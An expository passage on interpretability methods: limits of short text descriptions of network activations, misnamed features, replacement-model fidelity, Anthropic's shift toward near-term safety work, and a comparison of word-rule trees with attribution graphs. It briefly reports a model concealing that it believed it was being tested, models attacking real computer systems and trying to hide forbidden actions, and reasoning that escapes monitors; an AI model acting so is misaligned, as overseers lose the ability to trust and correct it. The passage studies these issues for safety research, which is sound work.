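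The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported their findings with other methods. A few sentences can therefore reveal important information that would be hard to find among thousands of separate features.

A short description of a neural network's activations must leave a lot out. Suppose the activations are 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most 100 × log₂(100,000) = 1,661 bits. The rest may be unimportant or easy to predict, but a reader can't tell whether it is from the description alone.

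A description can also contain false details. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. If one copy writes "a disappointed review of a French film" and the other uses only the word *disappointed*, the reconstruction can be accurate even if the film is Italian. In principle, the two copies could also use words in ways that people would misunderstand, so accurate reconstruction does not show that a person would understand the description correctly.

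Feature names can be wrong for similar reasons. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they first labelled one feature as meaning that the sum ends in 5, but it actually detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit many of the same examples, and the researchers found the mistake only by testing the feature on every pair of numbers below 100. Nobody can test a feature for a concept like disappointment on every possible input.

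An explanation can name features correctly and reconstruct activations accurately but still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in their replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original network. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over more layers. An explanation can therefore predict the immediate effect of a change and still be wrong about its effect on the output.

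### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models process information at different levels of detail.

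Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The shift is also a response to changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

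These reasons are only partly about size. A team facing urgent safety problems might postpone the search for a complete explanation even if it expected to find one eventually. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The two decisions suggest that leading researchers do not expect full descriptions of large models soon, but do not show that such descriptions are impossible.

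### Comparing word rules with explanations of networks

| | Word rules | Explanations of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Questions, especially when words interact or each gives a little evidence | Features, as dictionaries cover rarer and more specific concepts, and the connections between them |
| What people prune | Words and questions that do little to improve accuracy | Features and connections with little influence on an output |
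| What a name can hide | Little, if each question tests one word | A pattern of activations that a person cannot calculate from the text |
| How errors show | Wrong labels on new texts | Error nodes, unexpected results when researchers change the network, or no visible sign |

The most important difference is that a pruned word tree is itself the classifier, while a pruned attribution graph describes a network that still uses everything removed from the graph. Removing questions from the tree may make it less accurate, but the printed tree is still an exact account of how it works. Limiting the size of an attribution graph makes the explanation less faithful to the network.

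Extracted rules such as J-Miner's have the same problem as pruned graphs, because shortening the rules does not change the classifier they describe. Omissions from these descriptions are also harder to notice than omissions from a word tree. Pruning a useful question from the tree causes more mistakes on test texts, which anyone with the correct labels can count. A diagram that leaves out an important feature has no effect on the network's answers, so researchers may discover the omission only by changing that feature inside the network and seeing an effect that the diagram did not predict.
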